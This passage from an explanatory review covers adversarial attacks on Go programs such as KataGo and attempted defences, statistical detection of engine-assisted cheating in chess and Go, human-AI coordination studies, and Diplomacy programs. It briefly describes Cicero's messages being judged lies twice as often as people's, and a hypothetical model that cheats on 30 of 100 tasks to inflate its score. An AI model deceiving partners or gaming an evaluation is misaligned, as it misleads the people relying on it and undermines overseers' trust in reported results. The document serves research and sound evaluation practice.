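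This attacker also beat the unpatched KataGo, even when KataGo searched for a very long time.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps but isn't a practical solution, because ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

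The attacker loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's method by studying its games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

He also beat Leela Zero when it was searching 100,000 steps per move, and other people have used the method against several more leading programs. The attacker itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it chose its moves on the assumption that they would reply as KataGo would. A person who understood the method could adapt it to a different opponent. The human wins also rebut the objection that the attacker won only because it had access to KataGo's network.

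### Why ordinary games did not reveal the flaw

People had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The usual measures of strength would not have revealed it either.

Ratings work only if players can be ranked in a single order. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. No set of ratings can fit all four results. KataGo's rating predicts its results well against opponents who play normal Go, because the rating is based on games against such opponents.

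Average loss per move misses the flaw because the dangerous positions are so rare in ordinary play. Suppose one arises in every 10,000 games, KataGo makes 100 moves per game, and the resulting mistake costs it 100 percentage points of win probability. Its average loss rises by

100 / (10,000 × 100) = 0.0001 points per move

No one would notice such a small difference, but an opponent who knows how to reach these positions can do so in almost every game.

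The benchmark is likely to have the same blind spot. If KataGo scores its own moves, it will not penalize the ones that let the attacker surround the ring. Scoring them with Leela Zero may not help much, since people can beat that program in the same way. The blind spot probably has little effect on the studies that used these programs to score professionals' openings, because large rings of stones rarely form so early in a game.

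Exploitability is designed to measure this kind of weakness. Nobody can calculate it exactly for Go, but any successful attack gives a minimum. If two players alternate colours and both play perfectly, each will score 50% on average. An attacker wins 97.3% of the time against KataGo at 4,096 steps, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 47 percentage points. Judged by its results, KataGo is still superhuman against opponents who play normally, but not against people who know the attack.

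### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. The attacker learned a slightly different way to capture a ring and won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

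Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others. The first was to alternate between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, so that the defender would face many versions of the attack. The second was to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information from small neighbouring areas. They tried this because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large rings.

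They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
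| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages show that every defended program still had a serious weakness, but they do not rank the defences, because the attackers differed in how much they had trained and the defenders in how much they searched. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs only 64 search steps to be superhuman, so even the tests with 512 steps were against a very strong player.

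In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But the attacker has arranged the stones so that the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The attacker can then save a group that had seemed lost. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, and the gift would have been pointless even without the rule.

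The nine rounds of training gave partial protection. With a moderate amount of search, the defender learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained against. But new attackers could still find rings with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside. People see these differences as minor and find the defence about equally easy in each case. The defender seems to have learned to counter particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea.

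The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause. At 512 steps, the transformer even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents that misjudge the same positions, so neither side learns to build the trap or avoid it. This is plausible, but they did not test a strong Go program trained differently. They suggest training against a more varied group of opponents, or using methods that approximate an equilibrium.

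The defences did increase the computing needed to find successful attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Finding attacks with less computing could therefore allow much broader training, and Tseng and colleagues think a fully defended program may be possible. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of Go programs. It also mentioned ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders, a simple pattern that beginners learn.

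### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

People learned the attack on KataGo by studying an opponent's games. Professionals have also learned from surprising moves by superhuman programs, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Players traditionally made that type of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. He says the move won the game. He may be right, but a game's result cannot prove which move decided it, and a player cannot learn from one example when to try the idea again.

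Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that apply to many chess positions. AlphaZero's network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in this space, so that a position's score on the concept is

v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

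where z is the network's list of numbers for the position and v is a list of weights that defines the concept.

To find v, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rated worse. They looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher score at each step, or a lower one if the plan was to avoid something. Among these, they picked the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave nonzero weights only on the parts of the network that matter.

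Suppose the network represented each position with only three numbers. A position in the preferred line is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), and the matching position in a worse line is (0.4, 0.6, 0.5). The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so they correctly rank the preferred line higher. The weights (0, 0, 1) give both positions 0.5, so they do not separate the two lines.

Schut and colleagues then kept only concepts that were teachable and new to people. A concept was teachable if another program improved faster at positions involving it after seeing examples. To judge novelty, they compared how AlphaZero's network represented 17,184 positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, the representations of its own games spanned more independent directions, so some of those directions might correspond to ideas missing from human play. Before the network processed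 them, AlphaZero's games were less varied than the grandmasters' by the same measure, so more varied positions do not explain the difference.

This is only indirect evidence that an idea is new. The network learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may simply represent them in more detail. A grandmaster could also know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

In one example, White has a queen and rooks near Black's king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero moves the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. It evaluates this slow plan as the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues found it hard to give such concepts a simple name, so they taught the concepts through examples.

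The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

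The puzzles were new, so the grandmasters could not improve just by remembering the answers. But with only four people, even improvement by all four is weak evidence of a general effect. If each person were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16. Individual scores also vary a lot when there are few puzzles. To reliably detect an improvement from 30% to 50% in one player, a researcher would need about 93 puzzles before the teaching and another 93 after it, by the standards used earlier for the poker caller.

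The experiment also had no control group, so an improvement could have other causes. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have got better with practice. They might also have noticed that AlphaZero's answers were often surprising and become more willing to reject the obvious move, which would raise their scores even if they had not learned any particular concept.

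A stronger experiment would randomly assign players to study either examples of the tested concept or equally surprising examples of a different one. Half of each group would start with one set of puzzles and half with the other, to cancel out differences in difficulty. If the players who studied the tested concept improved more, neither practice nor a general taste for surprising moves could explain their larger gain.

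Schut and colleagues also counted a puzzle answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's, which has the same weakness as scoring Go professionals with the programs they train with. But the experiment tests learning more directly than the Go records do, because the researchers chose what the players studied and tested them on positions they had not just seen.

### When the strongest player is not the best partner

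Superhuman programs can also play on the same side as weaker players. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used chess variants in which two partners play against another team. In hand and brain, a popular variant of this kind, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move for a piece of that type.

The study teamed strong programs with weaker engines. Conventional chess engines were poor partners because they choose moves without taking their partner into account. Programs designed to work with weaker partners did better in these games than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess.

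A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a strong engine and a weak partner take turns choosing moves for the same side. The engine can play a sharp move that gives the team a 70% chance of winning if the partner finds the one correct follow-up, and a 20% chance otherwise. It can also play a quiet move that gives a 60% chance whatever the partner does. If the partner finds the correct follow-up 40% of the time, the sharp move gives

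(0.4 × 70) + (0.6 × 20) = 40%

An engine that assumes an equally strong partner will choose the sharp move. Accounting for the partner's limits would lead it to choose the quiet move and win 50% more often. A standard benchmark would still record a loss of 10 percentage points for the quiet move, because it assumes perfect play afterwards.

Judging moves by how human opponents reply raises a similar problem, except that here the errors come from the player's own side. To find the best partner, researchers have to keep the weaker player the same and compare the whole team's results. The partners in this study were engines, so it doesn't show how well the specially designed programs would work with people. People may make less predictable mistakes, and they can change how they play as they get used to a partner.

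## Accusing a player of cheating from engine agreement

An accusation of cheating concerns one person and often rests on only a few games, whereas most of the studies so far draw conclusions about groups of players or from very large numbers of moves. The usual evidence is that the player's moves match an engine's unusually often, but strong players often match engines without any help. In Carlson's filtered data, players rated above 2800 chose Stockfish's top move about half the time. An investigator therefore needs to know how often an honest player would be expected to match the engine in the same positions.

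### Comparing a player with the expected rate

Regan's procedure uses the model he developed with Haworth. For each position the player faced, the model estimates the probability that an honest player with the same rating would choose the engine's top move. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the player matched the engine M times, the gap in standard errors is

z = (M − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

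Suppose two players with the same rating each match the engine in 136 of 200 positions, or 68%.

| Kind of position | Chance of a match | Player A's positions | Player B's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as a recapture | 95% | 50 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 55% | 100 | 70 |
| Hard | 30% | 50 | 30 |
| Expected matches | – | 117.5 | 142.5 |
| Standard error | – | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| z | – | +3.0 | −1.2 |

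About one honest player in 800 would score as high as player A by chance. Player B agreed with the engine slightly less often than expected. Both players have the same raw agreement rate because player B had twice as many obvious moves to make. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) puts the threshold for this kind of test at around z = 4, which an honest player would exceed about once in 30,000 tests.

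These odds hold only if the probabilities are right. A young player who is improving quickly may be much stronger than their rating. If player A's true chance of a match was 60% in ordinary positions and 35% in hard ones, z falls from 3.0 to 1.8, a score that about one honest player in 27 would reach. The formula also treats each move as independent, but a player who chooses the same plan as the engine may match it several times in a row. Errors like these matter most when there are only a few games.

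A strict threshold protects honest players but misses anyone who cheats sparingly. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help* (2026) tested occasional help in games between engines. Two moves per game from a stronger engine raised White's average score from about 0.51 to 0.71, a gain equivalent to about 150 rating points.

Suppose a player cheats on two moves per game, in positions where they would have matched the engine 40% of the time anyway. This adds 1.2 matches per game on average. With 30 scored moves per game and the same variability as for player A, the expected z would reach 4 after about 60 games. According to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*, FIDE's commission accepted that statistics are very unlikely to detect a top grandmaster receiving help on a single move.

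### A Go case that began with one game

In March 2018 the referee of an online European team league ruled that the Italian player Carlo Metta had used the Go program Leela during a game. The referee forfeited all his games in that season's top division and banned him for that season and the next. In May an appeals commission reversed the decision because the evidence did not prove he had broken any rule. Pandanet (2018), which hosted the league, published both rulings.

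According to the forum thread *Decision* (2018), the evidence was that 98% of Metta's moves between moves 50 and 150, or 49 of about 50, were among Leela's top three choices. This is less extraordinary than it sounds, because counting three choices makes agreement much easier and strong players often reach high rates. A contributor to *Decision* analysed another of Metta's games and found the following.

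| Player | Moves among Leela's top three | Moves matching Leela's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Metta | 86% | 62% |
| His opponent | 80% | 68% |

Metta matched Leela more often than his opponent did by one count, but less often by the other. An investigator who chooses the count after seeing the results can therefore choose which player looks suspicious. Counting a match with any of Leela's top three choices is legitimate if the investigator decides to do so beforehand and compares the result with how often honest players match one of the top three.

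The game was also not a random sample, since it attracted attention because it resembled Leela's play. *Decision* gives a calculation that shows why this matters. If an honest player matches one of the top three choices 89% of the time, the chance of at least 49 matches in 50 moves is

0.89⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.11 × 0.89⁴⁹ ≈ 0.02

Someone who plays 60 games should expect about one such game, and has a 72% chance of at least one. Another contributor to *Decision* argues that a game chosen this way can only raise suspicion. A fairer test would set the suspicious game aside and analyse the player's other games.

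The appeals commission accepted that the referee had acted in good faith and that Metta's exceptional results made the suspicion understandable. But it said the appeal had exposed weaknesses in the analysis, and that outside help in internet games was "hard if not impossible" to prove with the available tools. It recommended stricter rules for online tournaments, such as requiring players to record themselves on camera.

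### More engines and more tests

An accuser can also inflate agreement by trying several engines, versions or search settings and reporting the best match. If ten settings each gave a false alarm 1% of the time, independently, at least one would do so 9.6% of the time. Engines make many of the same choices, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 1%. It is worse to count a move as a match if any of several engines chose it. A player who matches one engine in 50% of positions, and a second engine in a fifth of the rest, would have a combined match rate of 60%.

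Checking a player after every round also raises the chance of wrongly flagging an honest one. Turk and Polson propose a running score that starts at 1. After each game, the official multiplies it by a number that depends on how suspicious the game was and that averages no more than 1 for honest players. The chance that an honest player's score ever reaches 10,000 is at most one in 10,000, however often the official checks.

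Even a correctly calculated match total can miss a cheat because it ignores which positions the matches occurred in. Suppose a player faces 60 easy positions, with an 80% chance of matching the engine in each, and 40 hard ones, with a 30% chance in each. The expected total is 48 + 12 = 60 matches. A cheat who uses an engine in hard positions and deliberately avoids its choice in some easy ones might match 36 easy moves and 24 hard ones. The total is still 60, so z is zero overall, but it is 4.1 for the hard positions alone.

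Turk and Polson designed a test that uses the order of moves to detect players whose accuracy rises when positions become difficult. In simulations, it caught 98% of blatant cheats but very few subtle ones. However, their simplified model of cheating assumes that the accurate move comes one move after the difficult position. Someone who consults an engine in the difficult position itself may not leave that pattern, so the test needs trials on real games before anyone relies on it.

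### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a platform screens a million players, of whom 1,000 cheat. Its test catches half of the cheaters and flags one honest player in 10,000. It therefore flags 500 cheaters and about 100 of the 999,000 honest players, so about one flagged player in six is honest. Someone who mistakes the one-in-10,000 rate for the chance that a flagged player is honest will think the evidence is far stronger than it is.

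The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how common cheating is and how strict the test is.

| Cheats per million players | Honest players flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 99 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 17% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 999 | 67% |

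Nobody can calculate this share exactly for a real platform, because nobody knows how many players cheat. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help* reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules. If 1% of those closures were mistakes, Chess.com would be wrongly closing about 1,000 accounts a month.

Mistaken flags can also distort research. Carlson's filtered data would exclude any honest players whom Lichess had flagged for resembling an engine, as well as the cheats.

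### Carlsen and Niemann

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup, withdrew from the tournament and implied that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating in unrated online games as a teenager but denied ever doing so over the board.

FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* reports that investigators found no evidence that Niemann had cheated at the Sinquefield Cup or in his other over-the-board tournaments of the previous three years. The statistical analysis covered 13 tournaments from those years, and KEYT quotes the finding that his results had "peaks and troughs, consistent with his expected level of play". Niemann had sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for defamation. A court dismissed part of the case in June 2023, and the parties settled the rest that August.

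FIDE's ethics commission then cleared Carlsen of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation and of two other charges. It judged his suspicion reasonable, given Niemann's admission and a Chess.com report, even though the investigation had found no over-the-board cheating. It fined him €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason and said he should have complained confidentially to the organisers.

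The commission thus distinguished reasonable grounds for suspicion from proof, and the base-rate example supports this distinction. Past online cheating raises the probability of cheating before anyone examines the moves, which can justify a closer look at someone's games but can't show that the person cheated in a particular later game.

### Long winning streaks

Since 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik has published statistics about online players whose results he considered suspicious, including Hikaru Nakamura, David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky. FIDE's Fair Play Commission said that he relied mainly on winning streaks, game accuracy and performance ratings. The Commission asked several experts to review his claims.

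A long streak can look impossible if one considers it in isolation. Suppose a player wins 90% of games against much weaker opponents. The chance of winning a particular set of 45 games is 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.9%. But a streak can start after any game the player fails to win. In 20,000 games, the expected number of streaks of at least 45 wins is about

20,000 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 17

If the player wins only 80% of games, the expected number falls to 0.17. Whether a streak is surprising therefore depends on how many games the player has played and how strong the opponents were. Picking out the longest streak afterwards is the same mistake as picking out the game that most resembles Leela's play.

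The experts agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal play, according to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026). One of them, the grandmaster Smerdon, used Kramnik's own parameters to examine the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found only normal statistical variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's and Naroditsky's games in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly tournament.

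Kramnik replied that he studied "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks, and that the experts had misrepresented his method. He also said he was asking for investigations and had not accused anyone of cheating. The chamber of FIDE's ethics commission that heard the case found that the experts could not definitively show his method to be unreliable, because he had not fully disclosed it. That finding doesn't make the method reliable, since nobody can test it until Kramnik supplies the missing details.

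On 3 July 2026 the chamber unanimously found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. A majority also found that he had made reckless accusations of cheating. The chairman disagreed, arguing that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation. The chamber banned Kramnik from FIDE competitions for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community. FIDE stressed that the ruling concerned his public statements and did not decide whether his method was scientifically valid.

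Kramnik called the ruling unlawful (The Indian Express, *Vladimir Kramnik banned for 2 years*). The ruling is not final, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport is due to hear his appeal on 4 December 2026 (Championat, *Названа дата процедуры рассмотрения апелляции Крамника на решение ФИДЕ об отстранении*).

### Evidence beyond the moves

Online platforms say they combine moves with timing, behaviour and other evidence. The extra evidence can rule out most wrong flags. Suppose a second check in the screening example confirms half of the flagged cheats but only one in 100 of the flagged honest players. The number of correct flags then falls from 500 to 250, and the number of wrong flags falls from 100 to about one.

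The gain is this large only if the two checks make unrelated errors. A player who knows an opening thoroughly will play it quickly and accurately, so fast moves would add little to the evidence from engine agreement. A camera recording or a confession depends less on the moves.

Outsiders can't check how the platforms weigh their evidence, because the platforms don't publish their full methods. TarjeiJS reports in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that Regan's estimate of how many online games were affected in the Niemann dispute was well below Chess.com's. Without the details of both methods, outsiders can't tell which estimate is better.

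The platforms have a good reason for secrecy, since a cheat who knew the exact tests could learn to pass them. In the Kramnik case, the chamber also distinguished using an undisclosed method from publicising its results. It said that nobody responsible for the existing detection systems uses them to publish data about named individuals. That claim is too strong, since Chess.com published a report on Niemann, but keeping results confidential limits the harm from a wrong flag.

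A platform can keep its detection method secret and still let outsiders measure its errors. It could let an independent auditor run the system on a mix of closely supervised games and games in which volunteers secretly received engine help. The auditor could then publish how many honest players the system flagged and how many assisted players it missed, at each rating and speed of play.

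## What the game studies teach about aligning AI with human behaviour

Aligning an AI system with human behaviour can mean making it act as people act or making it do what people want. Games show the difference clearly because players often make moves they regret. An imitation model that reproduces those moves is working as intended, but few players would want advice from it.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish the best move in a position from the move a person will play, and a good chess tutor needs to know both.

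Suppose an imitation model gives a 40% chance that a pupil will play a pawn move that lowers their win probability by 15 percentage points, and a 2% chance that they will play a queen move that lowers it by 60 points. The expected loss is 0.40 × 15 = 6 points for the pawn move and 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points for the queen move, so the tutor should focus the lesson on the pawn move. If the tutor used only the engine's values, it would warn about the queen move, which the pupil is unlikely to play. It would recommend the pawn move 40% of the time if it sampled its advice from the imitation model.

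The tutor cannot learn what the pupil wants from either the engine or the imitation model. A pupil who wants to win a friendly game may welcome a warning before a blunder, while one who wants to improve may prefer to make the mistake and work out why it fails. Both could play the same moves, so the tutor would have to ask them.

### Cooking with a partner

Predicting what people will do should also help a program work with them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points.

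A program that trains only with copies of itself learns to play as if the other player will act as it does. This does little harm in a two-player competitive game. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a program picks an option worth at least 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In a cooperative game, it may choose a plan worth 8 points if its partner makes the right move, and get only 1 when the partner does something else.

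Carroll and colleagues trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents. They trained another agent with a model of human play built from recordings of pairs of people. They had only about 16 recordings for each of five kitchens, and they used half of these to build a second model that stood in for a person in simulated tests.

The agents trained with other agents scored very well together, but they struggled to match a program that simply imitated people when paired with the simulated person. The agent trained with the human model did better than that program.

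The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest the difference was smaller because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the simulated person could not do.

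In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the agents trained with other agents usually walked in only one direction and kept colliding with their human partners until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model sometimes led and sometimes followed.

The best partner in these tests therefore predicted human behaviour and chose a useful response, rather than acting as a person would, much as the tutor predicts the pupil's blunder in order to help. But Carroll and colleagues did not test the pure imitator with real people, so the evidence that it makes a worse partner comes only from simulation.

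The human model may also have helped because it behaved less predictably than an agent trained by self-play, so an agent that trained with it met a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents should also have provided variety and did not help. But they accept that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

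A later experiment gives this alternative some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test in the ring-shaped kitchen with 25 people and four agents. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained on several different conventions for sharing the work, scored above the average for people paired with an expert human partner. The P value was 0.045, which is weak evidence when four agents are tested. If none were truly better and the tests were independent, at least one would do this well by chance about 17% of the time.

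Training an agent with varied partners helps only if the partners' goals include the things people might want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game with both tomatoes and onions. One agent had trained with a varied pool of partners, all of which aimed for the highest score. When its human partner tried to make tomato soup, it kept adding onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. A person who dislikes onions has a different goal rather than less skill, and an agent that treats the official score as everyone's goal will get in their way.

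### Allies and rivals in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies, although only one can win outright. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The average score is always one-seventh, or 14.3%.

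Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, ran a 200-game tournament of Diplomacy without messages between players. Each game had one program and six people from a pool of 62. The people knew that one of the seven players was a program but not which one.

| Program | How it trained | Average score | Rank by rating, of 43 |
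|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |
| BRBot | Against a fixed imitation of human play | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |

The margins are one standard error. DORA had been superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but did slightly worse than average when it played against six people. Diplodocus-High beat it by 14 points, or about 2.8 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

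Both versions of Diplodocus used the penalty λ for departing from human play, described earlier for chess and Go. They modelled other players with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, to allow for differences in how closely those players followed human habits. After the first turn, they chose their own orders using the lowest value, so they predicted human-like play from others but were much freer to depart from it themselves.

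BRBot was trained to exploit an imitation model that blundered more often than people do, which may be why it did worse than Diplodocus. The four-point gap between them in the tournament is only about 0.7 standard errors, so games between programs are better evidence. In those games, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of one point. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

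Cicero, described by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, extended this approach to games with conversation. It predicts the other players' orders from the board and their messages, chooses a plan, and then uses a language model to write messages that fit the plan. In 2022 it played 40 games in an online league with five-minute turns. Its average score was 25.8%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

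Cicero scored 25.8%, which is 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3% among seven players. This comparison is more informative than the one Bakhtin and colleagues make with the opponents' average of 12.4%. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so once Cicero had 25.8%, its six opponents had to average (100 − 25.8) / 6 ≈ 12.4%.

The opponents in those games had not been told that a program was playing, and no message during a game suggested that anyone had noticed. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later ran 24 games in which the players did know (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). Cicero won 20 of them, but copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, with about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more.

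Wongkamjan and colleagues also examined how Cicero dealt with people. They asked players to enter their planned orders before each round of messages, and counted persuasion as successful if a player then followed a suggestion that was not in the plan.

| Measure, for messages sent to people | Human senders | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 7.1% | 14.4% |
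| Messages that broke a commitment, according to an automatic detector | 1.5% | 0.8% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero. Players suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected other people, although it seems to have broken fewer commitments than people did. The evidence on broken commitments is weak, because only about half of the messages the detector flagged had really broken one. Players knew that programs were taking part, so they may have distrusted messages that seemed to come from one, whatever the messages said.

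By the end of a game, players identified Cicero with an average F-score of 0.81. An F-score combines the share of Cicero's copies that a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right, and its maximum is 1. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero, but a player who accused everyone would have scored nearly 0.8 on the usual definition, because Cicero filled roughly two-thirds of the seats a human player faced.

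The criticism of Cicero's persuasion is stronger. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, sending messages about moves instead of random messages gained only 0.2 supply centres, within the margin of error, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's strength therefore seems to come mainly from its choice of orders. Its high scores in games with people show that it can win with play compatible with theirs, but not that it negotiates as they do.

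### Error consistency outside games

Researchers can make similar case-by-case comparisons outside games when each question has a right answer. Error consistency (κ), for example, measures whether two decision makers are right and wrong on the same questions more often than chance predicts. In one test, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people, but κ was 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, yet CORnet-S agreed with people no better than ResNet-50 did.

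Vision models trained on far more data still differ from people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports a κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for agreement between such models and people. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020 because the studies used different pictures.

Small differences between models are also unreliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated well-known results with confidence intervals. People still agreed more with one another than models did with people, but the intervals for models next to each other in the ranking overlapped, so the data were insufficient to determine their order. For example, if two decision makers are each right on 75% of 160 pictures and have an error consistency (κ) of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.37.

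A model can also become less like people as it becomes more accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives a simple identity for a model that answers the same questions as people:

accuracy − agreement with the typical person = (share of questions the model gets right and the typical person gets wrong) − (share on which the model makes the typical person's error)

Suppose the typical person gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. If a model answers 15 of those 20 correctly and gives the same wrong answer as that person on two, its accuracy over all 100 questions is 13 percentage points higher than its agreement with that person. The model could agree more often on those 20 questions only by copying more of the person's errors. Copying errors is useful for predicting a pupil's mistakes but harmful for correcting them.

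### Similar scores from different conduct

Like chess programs, AI agents that search through documents can score about as well as people overall while succeeding on different items. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and agents had similar overall accuracy on 500 questions, but agreement between people and each agent on which questions they got right was low (κ = 0.06 to 0.24).

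At least 70% of the models solved 24 of the 86 questions that people failed. People and one system differed on 107 questions. When only the people failed, they had usually not understood the text. When only the system failed, it had failed to find the right passage just as often as it had failed to understand the text. If a manager replaced people with agents because their totals were similar, many of the mistakes would be new, and the old checks might not catch them.

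A system's success rate can depend on whether the evaluator accepts how it got its answers. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and about 71% (50 / 70) if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. A reader can't learn from any one of these figures how often the model cheated, so the evaluator has to inspect the individual attempts and report what happened in them.

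### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models learn from human writing, so researchers have begun to compare the models' answers with people's. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and language models often fail on the same questions about everyday situations. Changing a single word could raise or lower the accuracy of both. Different language models also made very similar errors.

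If this holds more widely, a language model could help predict where people will make mistakes, even in tasks with no large record of human decisions. A company could, for example, use one to find confusing instructions before giving them to customers. But a model that predicts the most common answer may still be a poor substitute for a group of people, because people's answers vary.

Asking several models may not supply that range. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared labels from 32 language models with human labels on three sets of questions about whether one statement follows from another or explains it.

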